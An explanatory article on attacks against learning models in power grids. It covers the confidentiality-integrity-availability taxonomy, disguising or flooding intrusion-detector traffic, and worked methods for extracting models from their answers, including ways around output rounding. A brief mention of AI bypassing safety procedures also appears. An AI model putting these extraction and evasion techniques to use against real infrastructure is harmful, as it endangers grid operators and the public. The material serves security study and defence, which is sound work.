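# How attackers copy, mislead and disable learning models in critical infrastructure, with examples from the power grid

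## Learning models in the power grid and the three attacker goals

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit how a learning model has learned from data. A learning model is a program whose behaviour engineers fit to examples instead of writing it out as rules. In the early 2000s, researchers first worked out how to get messages past spam filters that learn, and they later turned to systems that recognise images and speech. More recently, some have studied attacks on critical infrastructure, meaning the electricity, water and transport systems that a society's other services depend on. Much of this work is on power grids, because utilities already use learning models and a wrong decision in a grid can have physical effects.

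An attacker can have three goals against a learning model in the power grid. The attacker violates the model's confidentiality by finding out how it works or what data went into it, its integrity by making it give wrong answers while operators go on trusting it, and its availability by leaving operators without a usable model. Security engineers have long applied these three terms to ordinary computer systems. Their meaning is less settled for learning models, and two papers can classify the same attack differently.

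### How a measurement reaches the control room

The voltage and current on a transmission line are too high for electronics to handle, so instrument transformers in the substation scale both down and a device converts the result into numbers. Under IEC 61850, the international standard for communication inside substations, a service called Sampled Values carries these numbers over the substation's network. *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids* (Sánchez Collado, 2026), a doctoral dissertation from Karlsruhe, describes two other services that work alongside it. GOOSE messages carry urgent signals, such as a command to open a circuit breaker, directly over Ethernet, skipping the higher protocol layers to save time. The Manufacturing Message Specification (MMS) is used for less urgent supervision, in which a client requests a device's readings or settings and the device replies. Substations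 also run older protocols such as Modbus, which dates from 1979. Its network version has no built-in authentication or encryption, so a device cannot tell from the protocol alone whether a message is genuine.

A gateway collects the readings and forwards them to the control room, where a supervisory system stores and displays them. Instruments drift and messages go missing, so the readings never agree perfectly. Software therefore computes the voltages and phase angles that best fit all the measurements, then checks that the remaining disagreement is no larger than ordinary noise would explain. This is called state estimation, and operators work from the result. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026), a presentation from the National Laboratory of the Rockies in the United States, lists the operators' tasks as collecting data, evaluating the state of the grid, transferring power, forecasting,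 scheduling and dispatching, which means deciding which generators run and at what output.

An attacker can intervene at any step of this route by reading the traffic or writing to it. Read access provides examples for imitating a model, and write access lets the attacker change what a model receives. An attacker may have only one kind of access, but many published attacks need only one.

### What learning models do with the measurements

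The most familiar use is load forecasting, in which a model predicts demand over the coming hours or days from past demand, weather and the calendar. Operators use the forecast to decide which generators to commit. They can run short of reserve if the forecast is too low, and they pay for generators they do not need if it is too high.

Models that recognize faults and power-quality problems take the shape of the voltage or current wave as input and return a label, such as voltage sag, harmonic distortion or brief transient. Sánchez Collado notes that convolutional neural networks, which search a signal for characteristic local patterns, can identify such events in real time and support preventive maintenance. Related models detect corrosion, cracks and encroaching vegetation in photographs of lines and insulators.

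Stability assessment estimates whether the remaining generators would stay synchronized and voltages would recover if the grid lost a large generator or a line now. Engineers can simulate each such event, but the simulations take time. A model trained on many simulated cases can give an approximate answer almost at once.

Intrusion detectors label network traffic or measurements as normal or as an attack. Older detectors compare traffic with the signatures of known attacks, and learning detectors supplement them by recognising departures from patterns in their training data. For grid control, researchers use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulated grid and learns to favour those that earn a higher score. The newest tools help operators by summarising alarms or answering questions about alarms in ordinary language.

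These uses vary widely in how much opportunity people have to check a model's output before it takes effect. A planner may have hours to question a strange forecast, while an automatic controller may act before anyone has looked. An intrusion detector's output is harder to check because most of the time it raises no alarm, and operators rely on the absence of alarms as much as on the alarms themselves.

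### What utilities use and what they are still testing

Utilities already use AI to help forecast demand and rank maintenance work, Wilden (2026) reported in October in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, but uneven output and output nobody can audit are holding back wider deployment. One expert told her that few utilities would be able to retrace which data an AI system had used, what it had then done and why. The expert was talking about ordinary management, but this also affects security, because a utility that cannot reconstruct how a wrong answer came about will struggle to tell an attack from an ordinary error.

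Grid operators report a wider range of applications. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (ERCOT, 2025), a white paper from the organisation that runs most of the Texas grid, lists uses of machine learning in both operations and planning. However, it describes what real-time decision support systems "can" do for operators, which is weaker evidence than a record of daily use. Not all utilities use machine learning even for forecasting. *Santee Cooper partners with Google in shift toward AI-driven forecasting* (DiGangi, 2026) describes a state-owned utility in South Carolina that in September still only planned to use AI tools for weather, load and financial planning.

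Waveform recognition is somewhere between trial and routine use. Southern California Edison's AWARE system looks for subtle waveform distortions that may indicate stressed equipment. According to T&D World (2025), a trade magazine, the company had begun the project two years earlier, and such tools were "moving closer to" detecting trouble before a fault occurs.

Most of the assistants for operators are being tested. In April 2026, EPRI (2026), the electricity industry's research institute, was offering free trials of aLLarMa, a tool that takes plain-English questions about alarms and network data and helps rank the urgent alarms. Choi's presentation shows a similar alarm dashboard that runs its AI model on site. In July, Larson (2026) reported in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy was funding tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real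 time. Outside the control room, ERCOT and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are working on machine learning for planning new grid connections, as Walton (2026) reported in December in *Machine Learning Curves*.

For stability assessment, learned control and much of intrusion detection, the public evidence of learning models in use comes mainly from research. *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids* (Sánchez, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2024) calls learning components in smart grids "already a reality", which is plainly true of forecasting. But the detectors that Sánchez Collado attacks in the later dissertation run in a laboratory testbed or come from open-source collections, and the dissertation's overview of grid applications does not mention stability assessment. An attack on a forecaster therefore concerns a system that utilities depend on now, while an attack on a reinforcement-learning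 controller mostly concerns one that somebody might install later.

Governments have begun to worry about dependence on learning models. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued in December with partner agencies from several countries, covers AI in the equipment that runs physical processes. CISA warns of dangers that don't require an attacker, such as models that drift away from the process they describe and AI that bypasses safety procedures.

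### Sorting attacks by goal and phase

A learning model's confidentiality covers its parameters (the numbers fitted during training), its behaviour and its training data. Model extraction is the unauthorised reconstruction of the parameters or behaviour. In membership inference, an attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. In model inversion, the attacker tries to infer features of the training data from the model's outputs. Both could expose households' habits if a forecasting model was trained on their meter readings.

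Attackers also differ in when they act. Some interfere with training, and others deal with a finished model in use. Sánchez and colleagues cross these two phases with the three goals:

| Phase | Integrity | Availability | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model in use | Evasion (adversarial examples); test-time poisoning | Sponge attack | Model extraction; model inversion; membership inference |
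| Training | Poisoning, for example backdoors | Indiscriminate poisoning; sponge poisoning | Model inversion with poisoning |

Evasion means altering the inputs to a model in use so that it makes mistakes. Poisoning means tampering with the data a model learns from. A backdoor is a form of poisoning that plants a hidden trigger, so that a later input containing it makes the model give the answer the attacker wants. Indiscriminate poisoning lowers the model's performance overall. Poisoning can also make the finished model leak more information than it otherwise would. Sponge attacks make a model use far more time or energy on each answer, either through inputs that require more computation or, in sponge poisoning, through changes to its training.

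Sánchez and colleagues also list the type of access control relevant to each cell. Authentication, which checks that inputs are genuine, is relevant to evasion and sponge attacks. Attacks on training call for both authentication and authorisation, which sets rules on which data may influence the model. They recommend rules on who may query the model, and logs of who did, against confidentiality attacks.

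Some attacks involve both phases. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, their taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that a backdoor needs access to both. A model that keeps learning in service also blurs the line between the phases, because its inputs later become training data. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) warned in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* that an adversary can steer such a model gradually, and that this may be hard to detect. A load forecaster that an operator retrains on each month's recorded demand would be vulnerable to such steering. Test-time poisoning is in the upper row because it targets models that keep adjusting themselves after deployment.

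### What the attacker knows

Researchers classify attacks as white-box, grey-box or black-box according to how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows nothing about the model's internals but may be able to submit inputs and observe the outputs. Grey-box attacks fall between the two. Vassilev and colleagues give the examples of an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters, and one who has data resembling the training data and knows which features the model uses.

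White-box experiments are unrealistic for most outsiders. Sánchez and colleagues associate these experiments with insiders and treat them as the worst case. They are useful for testing because a defence that survives an attacker who knows everything need not depend on secrecy. Barreno and colleagues similarly assumed in 2006 that the learning algorithm itself is common knowledge.

The sources disagree about which level of attacker knowledge is most realistic. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical, because they need only a system's normal interfaces. Sánchez and colleagues consider grey-box knowledge, where some details leak or are public, more common in real applications. The grid gives some support to the second view. Unlike a cloud service that anyone with an account can query, a detector inside a substation has no public interface, so an outsider might find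 it easier to read the relevant standard than to query the model even once.

Older papers may use these labels differently. In *SoK*, a survey of security and privacy in machine learning, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) call an attack white-box when the adversary has "some information" about the model or its original training data. Under the 2025 NIST definition, many such attacks would be grey-box. Reported success rates for "white-box attacks" can therefore rest on very different assumptions about what the attacker knows.

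An attacker's knowledge is also distinct from their ability to act. A contractor with a copy of the model file but no connection to the network has white-box knowledge but cannot alter any measurements. Someone who controls one meter may be able to falsify its readings without knowing that a model exists.

### Where the definitions part ways

Barreno and colleagues built their first definitions around an intrusion detector. In an integrity attack, the detector labels an intrusion as normal. An availability attack is broader. It causes so many missed intrusions and false alarms that the system becomes useless, and administrators may even have to switch it off. Four years later, *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) shifted the emphasis to false alarms. In this version, availability attacks deny service "usually via false positives", which block harmless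 traffic. The paper's example is an unscrupulous merchant who wants a filter to treat a competitor's sales traffic as an intrusion.

This scheme is clear and mostly works for detectors, but it does not fit the grid's other learning models. A forecast of 9,400 megawatts against an actual demand of 10,000 is neither a missed intrusion nor a false alarm, and the 2010 paper is explicitly limited to yes-or-no classifiers, leaving models with numerical output for later work. The scheme also depends on which answer counts as "positive". Papernot and colleagues rightly call false positives in face recognition an integrity problem, because a positive there is a match and a false one admits the wrong person. For Barreno and colleagues a positive is an alarm, so a false positive is an availability problem.

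Papernot and colleagues define integrity attacks by the attacker's control over the model's output. Availability attacks aim to make the output worse or slower, or to block access to it. They stress that the two kinds of attack have closely related goals and often use the same methods. They also call availability "ill defined" for a model in isolation and say it makes sense only for the system around the model. For example, a forecasting program on a disconnected computer may be slow or inaccurate, but it counts as unavailable only if someone needs its forecast.

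The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues shows the same overlap. It lists model poisoning under both integrity violations, which force a model to produce predictions that suit the adversary, and availability breakdowns, which disrupt other people's timely and reliable access to the service. Knowing how an attacker tampered with a model is therefore not enough to determine the attacker's goal.

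The difference over the third goal is one of vocabulary. Vassilev and colleagues classify model extraction as a privacy attack, and explain that their field tends to use "privacy" for leaks about the model as well as leaks about its training data. Papernot and colleagues treat confidentiality and privacy as separate terms but note that they are closely related. "Confidentiality" is the better word for infrastructure, because somebody who copies a substation's intrusion detector may gain a great deal without learning anything about any person.

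Sánchez and colleagues, writing about power grids, define an integrity violation as one in which performance suffers "without affecting normal operation". This could refer to the operation of the model, which would keep running and returning answers, or to that of the control room or the grid. It cannot refer to the grid, because they also warn that integrity attacks may have cascading effects on grid stability. Sánchez Collado's dissertation has better wording in one place, where integrity attacks preserve the "apparent normal operation" of the underlying system. "Apparent" correctly bases the definition on what people can observe. The dissertation's section on threat models, however, keeps the old phrase.

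### A rule based on reliance

A remark in the 2010 paper by Barreno and colleagues, outside its formal definitions, could be the basis for a better test. Users who detect a failure may lose confidence in the system and abandon it, but the risks can be even greater if they don't detect it. The two cases differ in what the users do, even if the same model makes the same errors in both.

From here on, an error counts as an integrity violation while operators still rely on the model's output. It counts as an availability violation once they cannot use the output because the model has crashed or responds too late, or will not use it because they do not trust it. If an automatic system acts on the output without a person in between, its continued use also counts as reliance.

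The rule puts some attacks in a different category from the one Sánchez and colleagues give them. They class indiscriminate poisoning as an attack on availability, arguing that a sufficiently inaccurate model is no more useful than having no model. That holds if the damage is obvious. But if poisoning raises a forecasting model's average error from two per cent to four and the planners keep using it, the attack violates integrity until somebody notices. An attack can therefore change category while it is under way, even if the attacker does nothing more.

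Classifying an attack this way requires knowing how operators respond, but experiments on stored data do not involve operators. They measure how far accuracy falls, which does not show whether a control room would stop using the model.

### One intrusion detector, attacked three ways

One example is a learning detector that monitors the MMS traffic between a station computer and the protective relays in one substation. It labels each message as normal or as part of an intrusion, and its alarms appear on a screen in the control room.

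An attacker who targets confidentiality records traffic and, where possible, the detector's verdicts, and uses them to train a surrogate, a model that behaves like the detector. Nothing changes on the operators' screen. An attacker who targets integrity disguises hostile messages so that the detector labels them normal, and the operators, seeing no alarms, assume that nothing is wrong. An attacker who targets availability only has to trigger alarms on harmless messages until the staff mute the detector, or slow it down until its verdicts arrive too late to be useful.

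The last two goals affect a detector's recall, precision and accuracy differently. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100,000 messages pass in a day and 20 of them belong to an intrusion. Recall is the share of intrusion messages that the detector catches, precision is the share of its alarms that are correct, and accuracy is the share of all messages that it labels correctly.

| | No attack | Integrity attack | Availability attack |
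|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion messages caught | 19 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| False alarms | 10 | 10 | 5,000 |
| Recall | 95% | 5% | 95% |
| Precision | 66% | 9% | 0.4% |
| Accuracy | 99.99% | 99.97% | 95.00% |

The integrity attack barely changes accuracy, although the detector now misses almost the entire intrusion. Sánchez Collado warns that accuracy is misleading when one class vastly outnumbers the other, as it usually does in network traffic. The operators cannot compute any of these percentages without knowing which messages were hostile. They see only the number of alarms, so the second day, with 11, looks better to them than the first, with 29, or the third, with 5,019.

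The availability attack does not change recall, so the detector still flags the same share of real attacks. But staff would have to find 19 real alarms among 5,019. Once they stop trying, the availability violation is complete, and the attacker can send undisguised commands because nobody is watching the detector.

A surrogate makes both of these attacks easier to prepare. The attacker can try disguises on it in private and send the real detector only those that succeed, as Papernot and colleagues describe. The method relies on transfer, the tendency of an input that misleads one model to mislead another trained for the same task. In the grid studies that Sánchez and colleagues surveyed, the researchers breached confidentiality by building surrogates, so that their integrity attacks would not need access to the target's internals.

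An attacker can also use a surrogate to prepare attacks on availability. It can help them find harmless messages that set off alarms, or estimate which poisoned examples would do the most damage. Papernot and colleagues say the search for poisoned examples takes a lot of computation, because each candidate may require training a model again. A surrogate is less reliable for planning sponge attacks, since it may closely match the target's answers but take a different amount of time to produce them. Copying a detector can also affect availability more directly. A utility that discovers the copy may withdraw the detector as a precaution, even if it has made no errors.

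All of this depends on the surrogate resembling the target. Sánchez and colleagues observe that the studies they reviewed assume the attacker has data for training models similar to the real ones. That is a strong assumption for a detector inside a substation.

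## Reconstructing a model from its answers

An attacker who can choose a model's inputs and read its answers can copy the model without data resembling its training data. Each exchange, called a query, gives the attacker some information about the model's parameters, and enough queries can determine them all. A forecasting service sold over the internet is open to this kind of attack. The number of queries needed depends on the type of model, how detailed its answers are and how close a copy the attacker wants.

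### Three queries for three unknowns

The simplest case is logistic regression, which many simple detectors use. The model multiplies each of its d input features by a weight, adds a constant b, and converts the total into a probability p:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b))

The attacker can undo the conversion by taking the log-odds of the answer, meaning the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p):

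ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b

The attacker chose the inputs and has read p, so each query gives a linear equation in which only the weights and the constant are unknown. With d + 1 queries that give linearly independent equations, the attacker can solve for all d weights and the constant.

Suppose a detector has two features, with weights 2 and −1 and a constant of 0.5. Three queries are enough:

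| Query | Answer | Log-odds | What the attacker works out |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.50 | Constant: 0.50 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.50 | First weight: 2.50 − 0.50 = 2.00 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.50 | Second weight: −0.50 − 0.50 = −1.00 |

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) tried this on models they had trained on public datasets. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and every copy gave the same label as its original on all the inputs they tested. The number of queries does not depend on the amount of training data, so an attacker needs only d + 1 answers even if the owner trained the model on a billion records.

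Rounding the detector's answers, the obvious remedy, makes the attacker's copy less accurate but still useful. If the detector reports one decimal place, the three answers become 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4, and the attacker calculates weights of about 1.79 and −0.81 and a constant of 0.41. The line where the copy switches from "normal" to "alarm" is at an angle of only about two degrees to the original's. The two models disagree on a few inputs, such as (0.7, 2), where the original gives a probability of 0.475 and the copy 0.509.

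An attacker can get around the rounding with a few dozen extra queries, because rounded answers change at known probabilities. With the second feature held at zero, the answer switches from 0.6 to 0.7 where the true probability is 0.65, and from 0.8 to 0.9 where it is 0.85. The attacker can find these two points, at 0.0595 and 0.6173 on the first feature, by repeatedly halving an interval. Between them the log-odds rise from 0.619 to 1.735, which gives a slope of 2.00, the exact weight of the first feature.

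### Decision trees and neural networks

A decision tree applies a series of tests to the input, such as whether a voltage is below some threshold, and ends at a "leaf" with a fixed answer. Its output jumps from leaf to leaf, so there is no smooth equation to solve. Tramèr and colleagues instead identified each leaf by the confidence value returned with the answer. They varied one feature at a time until this value changed, which located a threshold, then explored the leaf on the other side in the same way. Copying a tree with 26 leaves on BigML, a commercial service, took 1,722 queries, or 1,150 when they also used the service's option of leaving features blank.

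The method can miss a threshold if two leaves share the same value. One tree had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct values, and the copy matched it on just 92% of test data when no queries left features blank. Trees that predict a number, such as load forecasters, are easier to copy because their leaves rarely share a value.

Neural networks pass the input through layers of units called neurons. In the most common design, known as ReLU, a neuron outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. A graph of the network's output is therefore made of straight pieces that meet at kinks, where a neuron switches on or off.

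A network with one input and one neuron shows how the attack works. Let its output be 3 × max(0, 2x − 1). The slope is 0 below x = 0.5 and 6 above it. An attacker who finds this kink and measures the slope on both sides learns where the neuron switches and that its incoming and outgoing weights multiply to 6. The attacker cannot tell from the answers whether the weights are 2 and 3 or 1 and 6, but this doesn't matter, since both versions give the same output for every input. With more inputs, the change of slope in each direction gives the relative sizes of the neuron's weights. A further step determines which side of the kink the neuron is active on. Once the attacker has the whole first layer, they can calculate its outputs and attack the second layer in the same way.

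Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, developed this attack by treating the parameters like the secret key of a cipher. They copied a network of about 100,000 parameters, trained to read handwritten digits, with about 3 million queries in under an hour. The copy's output differed from the original's by at most about 0.00000003. Their attacker could send any input, received answers at full numerical precision and knew the network's architecture (the number and size of its layers).

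For several years, attacks of this type could not get past about the third layer. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deep*, traced this partly to kinks from deeper layers that the method mistook for kinks in the layer under attack. With corrections, they recovered almost all the weights of networks with eight layers of eight neurons each. These networks are very small, but earlier attacks of this type had not reached that depth. The relative error was at most 0.00036 on 73% of the input space.

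Attackers also have less and less need to know a model's architecture in advance. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, studied convolutional networks, the type used to recognise faults in waveforms. Each neuron in a convolutional layer receives only a small window of the input, so its weights for everything outside the window are zero. The pattern of zeros in the recovered weights therefore reveals the size and spacing of the windows. The researchers identified the architecture of every network they tested, with only a few extra queries.

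No extraction attack can succeed with few queries against every network. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) proved that a network's distinctive behaviour can be confined to a tiny part of the input space, so an attacker may have to search nearly all of that space to find it. If each feature can take 256 values, a layer of 12 neurons can make the attacker use on the order of 4 billion queries. Query counts in experiments are low because the networks attacked are the kind that ordinary training produces.

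### When the model returns only a label

Many detectors report only "alarm" or "normal", so the attacker has to find the boundary between the two by taking one input with each label and repeatedly halving the distance between them. The attacker cannot recover the scale of a logistic regression's weights from labels alone, because multiplying all the weights by ten changes the model's probabilities but never its labels.

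For logistic regression, Tramèr and colleagues needed about 2,050 queries on average to recover the boundary this way, fifty times as many as when the model returned probabilities. They needed fewer queries when they trained a rough copy, queried the original where the copy was least certain, and retrained the copy. After 827 queries on average, the copy matched the original on over 99% of tested inputs. Small neural networks took about 108,000 queries, and the copies matched them on 98 to 99% of tested inputs.

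Methods for exactly recovering deeper networks from labels are recent. The boundary between two labels bends wherever it crosses a point at which a neuron switches, and these bends reveal the weights. In September 2026, Ito, Miura and Todo used them to copy trained networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each (*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*). They describe this as the first complete attack of its kind on trained deep networks. The copies gave the same label as the originals on over 98% of 100,000 random inputs, but the networks had been trained to recognise images, and agreement on real images could be higher or lower.

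A month earlier, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) had recovered the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a classic digit-recognition network, in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*. Those layers have only 2,550 weights, yet the attack took about 2.1 billion queries. An earlier attack that used the network's numerical outputs needed about 164 million.

Even this may be optimistic for other networks. According to *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), a single neuron that is almost always active can block a label-only attack, because the attacker has to see it switch off to learn its weights directly. Seeing this becomes exponentially harder in deeper networks. Ito and colleagues infer some of the missing weights from the next layer, but their networks were narrow.

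For every attack, the table below assumes that a query costs $0.0001 and takes about a tenth of a second, as Tramèr and colleagues found at Amazon in 2016.

| Target | Answer returned | Queries | Price | Time, one query after another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (Tramèr and colleagues) | Probability | 41 | under 1 cent | 4 seconds |
| Logistic regression (Tramèr and colleagues) | Label | 827 | 8 cents | 1.4 minutes |
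| Decision tree, 26 leaves (Tramèr and colleagues) | Label and confidence | 1,150 | 12 cents | 2 minutes |
| Network, 100,000 parameters (Carlini and colleagues) | Full-precision number | 3 million | $300 | 3.4 days |
| LeNet-5, convolutional layers (Chen and colleagues) | Label | 2.1 billion | $209,000 | 6.6 years |

The last two rows are for attacks on networks that ran on the researchers' own machines, where a query takes almost no time. Against a remote service, the label-only attack on LeNet-5 would take too long to be practical unless the service answered many queries at once.

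### How close the copy has to be

Jagielski and colleagues distinguish a copy's accuracy, which is how often it gives the correct answer, from its fidelity, which is how often it gives the same answer as the original, right or wrong. They call a copy functionally equivalent if it agrees with the original on every possible input. An attacker cannot recover the exact parameters of a ReLU network from its answers, because many sets of parameters behave identically, as in the example with weights 2 and 3. "Exact recovery" therefore means functional equivalence, in practice up to a small numerical error.

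A copy can be more accurate than the original model but have low fidelity to it. Suppose a detector labels 95 of 100 recorded events correctly and misses five intrusions. A copy that labels all 100 correctly is more accurate, but its fidelity is only 95%. An attacker relying on it would wrongly expect the detector to catch those five intrusions. A copy with perfect fidelity would miss the same five, which are the ones the attacker most wants to know about.

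What the attacker plans to do next determines which property matters:

- **Using the model without paying for it** takes only accuracy. A competitor who wants a good load forecast has no use for the original's mistakes.
- **Evasion** takes fidelity near the boundary between labels, but not necessarily a lot of it. Tramèr and colleagues cite an attack in which a substitute network that matched its target on only about 80% of inputs was still good enough for misleading inputs to transfer.
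- **Membership inference** takes a copy whose confidence values closely follow the original's, because the attack looks for records on which the model is unusually sure.
- **Examining what the model has learned internally**, for instance whether it picks up on attributes unrelated to its task, takes functional equivalence.

A close copy also helps with model inversion. Earlier researchers had needed about 20,600 queries to reconstruct one face from a face-recognition model trained on photographs of 40 people, or about 800,000 for all 40. Tramèr and colleagues copied the model with 41,216 queries and could then reconstruct all 40 faces on their own computer. Copying first would similarly save queries for an attacker who wanted to learn about many households from a model trained on their meter readings.

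### Copying commercial models

Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2016 that models on the live services of Amazon and BigML could be reconstructed from their answers. They attacked only models in their own accounts and reported the problem to the companies. Jagielski and colleagues later copied an image classifier by training a new model on its answers instead of solving for its weights. The classifier had been trained on a billion proprietary images, and they queried it with part of a public collection of 1.3 million.

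Attackers can copy large language models in the same way, by training on their replies. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which a copy came close to the performance of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with minimal resources. Such a copy can do much of the same work without sharing the original's parameters.

The survey is less convincing about criminals copying models. Its most striking real-world example is a $35 million voice fraud in the United Arab Emirates, but it does not name any model that the fraudsters copied. The research demonstrations are stronger evidence. They show that commercial models can be copied, although none of them involved a utility's model.

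### What countermeasures cost each side

Giving less detailed answers is the easiest countermeasure, but its effect varies. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding probabilities to four or five decimals did nothing to protect logistic regressions with several classes. Rounding to two or three decimals weakened the attack, but it still did far better than an attack that used only labels. Rounding confidence values to three or four decimals badly disrupted the attack on most classification trees. It did not protect trees that predict numbers, because their predictions themselves identify the leaf.

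Very fine rounding of a neural network's outputs can stop one extraction attack but not another. In *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja rounded outputs to multiples of about 0.0000000005. This stopped the 2020 attack by Carlini and colleagues in all nine trials, because that attack measures even smaller changes. Noman and colleagues then wrote a new attack that takes much larger steps and counts how many rounding levels the output crosses, much like the search for switching points in the logistic regression. It worked until they made the rounding roughly 65,000 times coarser.

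Even that coarser rounding changes outputs by only about five parts in a million on average, or 0.05 megawatts in a forecast of 10,000. No planner would notice, so the title seems too harsh on the defence. The bigger problem is that rounding may not stop the attack. At the coarser setting, the attack still copied one of six small networks, and a preliminary attack on a network with two hidden layers succeeded despite far coarser rounding. However, the students set a low bar for success, counting any copy whose average error was below half the size of the average output.

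Returning only a label forces the attacker to make many more queries, but operators can then no longer tell an alarm with 51% confidence from one with 99%, which they may need to decide what to look at first. A load forecaster cannot use this defence because its users need the number. Tools that also explain their answers may give away more with each query.

Owners can also try to train models that are harder to copy. In *Train to Defend*, Kurian and Aysu (2025) proposed what they called the first defence against attacks that recover a network's parameters by cryptanalysis. By November 2026, *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) had described a way around it. Differential privacy has a different purpose, which is to limit how much any single training record can affect a model. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a model that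 ignores its training data and sets every weight to zero, which makes it perfectly private but still easy for anyone to copy.

Query limits work well against attacks that need many queries but do little to stop those that need few. At 1,000 queries a day, copying the 100,000-parameter network would take eight years, but an attacker could copy a typical logistic regression in a morning. Attackers can also spread their queries over several accounts. Limits are practical for a forecasting service whose customers ask for a few forecasts an hour, but not for an intrusion detector, which has to label every message it receives. Any messages over the limit would go unchecked.

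Operators could also watch for unusual queries. Attacks on neural networks often use arbitrary numbers, or long series of inputs that differ by tiny amounts, while real grid measurements obey physical laws and usually change gradually, so a monitor should be able to tell them apart. The attacker can respond by sending only plausible inputs and accepting a trained copy of lower fidelity, and a few dozen queries to a logistic regression might not stand out anyway. Storms and major faults also produce unusual inputs, and a service that refused to answer them would leave operators without a forecast when they most need one.

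A watermark can give a model's owner evidence of theft, but it does not prevent copying. The owner trains the model to give distinctive answers to a few secret inputs, then checks whether a suspected copy gives the same answers. This could help a vendor whose competitor sells a copied forecaster, but it is of little use to a utility, because an attacker who copies a detector to practise evading it will keep the copy private. The secret inputs also work much like a backdoor, and a utility may not want deliberately odd answers in a model that protects equipment. However, *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) cites an experiment in which adding a backdoor made later attempts to copy the model less effective.

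## Reconstructing a grid model that has no public interface

Attackers can extract a model through queries only if it answers outsiders, and Sánchez Collado notes that such models are uncommon in critical infrastructure. Even load forecasters often run on secure platforms that hide their internal details from the public, according to *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025). That paper's own black-box attack still depends on queries, so an outsider who cannot obtain forecasts cannot carry it out. The attacker raises and lowers each input slightly, then compares the two forecasts to find out how strongly that input affects the result. A forecaster that takes in five quantities for each of the past 24 hours has 120 inputs, so measuring them all once takes 240 forecasts.

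An attacker who cannot query a grid model can still train a surrogate on public or similar data, learn the structure of the grid from measurements or prices, or infer the model's verdicts from how its operators react. An insider, or an intruder who reaches the computer where the model is stored, can also copy the file itself. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) classes this copying as direct theft rather than extraction.

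There is little research on extracting grid models. *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reviews attacks on grid models but leaves extraction to future research. Sánchez and colleagues (2024) found that only four of 34 grid studies touched on confidentiality, and they listed extraction in substations as an open problem.

### Training on similar data

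The simplest route is to collect examples of the same task, train a surrogate model on them and hope that it shares the target's weaknesses. The surrogate is not trained on the target's outputs, so it learns to do the task rather than to imitate the target. Suppose both models correctly label 95% of events as "normal" or "alarm". They agree on every event if they make the same mistakes, but on only 90% of events if their mistakes never overlap. Without some of the target's outputs, the attacker cannot tell which figure is closer to the actual agreement.

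Obtaining the target model's answers does not fully solve the attacker's problem either. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025), a study of copied image classifiers, found that substitute models reproduce a target's correct answers much better than its errors, and the errors matter most for evasion.

An attacker can match the utility's training data more closely for some types of model than for others. Much of a load forecaster's training data is public, so an outsider can train on nearly the same records as the utility. Voltage sags and harmonics look broadly alike from one grid to the next, so data from another grid can help an attacker imitate a model that recognises them. Substation traffic is much harder to imitate because it depends on which devices the utility bought, how engineers configured them and how often the station computer polls them. Utilities do not normally publish these details.

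### What past measurements give away

An attacker without real training data could simulate it from a good description of the grid. Utilities keep the details of their lines private, but recorded measurements contain much of the same information.

State estimation starts from an equation that links the measurements z to the unknown voltages and angles x:

z = Hx + e

Here e is noise, and H is the measurement matrix. H depends on which lines exist, where the meters are, and each line's reactance, which determines how readily power flows along it. The equation is a linear approximation of the grid's behaviour.

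A grid with three buses (the points where lines meet) and three lines shows what the measurements reveal. Each line has a meter for the power flowing through it. With bus 1 as the reference, only two angles are unknown, and these two numbers determine all three flows. The flows therefore cannot vary independently. Suppose the attacker records two snapshots, in megawatts:

| Snapshot | Bus 1 to 2 | Bus 2 to 3 | Bus 1 to 3 |
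|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| B | 60 | −5 | 25 |

The attacker guesses that the third flow is always a times the first plus b times the second. The snapshots give two equations, 30 = 40a + 10b and 25 = 60a − 5b, so a is 0.5 and b is 1. Every set of flows that this grid can produce follows the same rule, so they all lie on one plane in three-dimensional space. In a larger grid, the plane becomes a subspace with more dimensions, called the column space of H.

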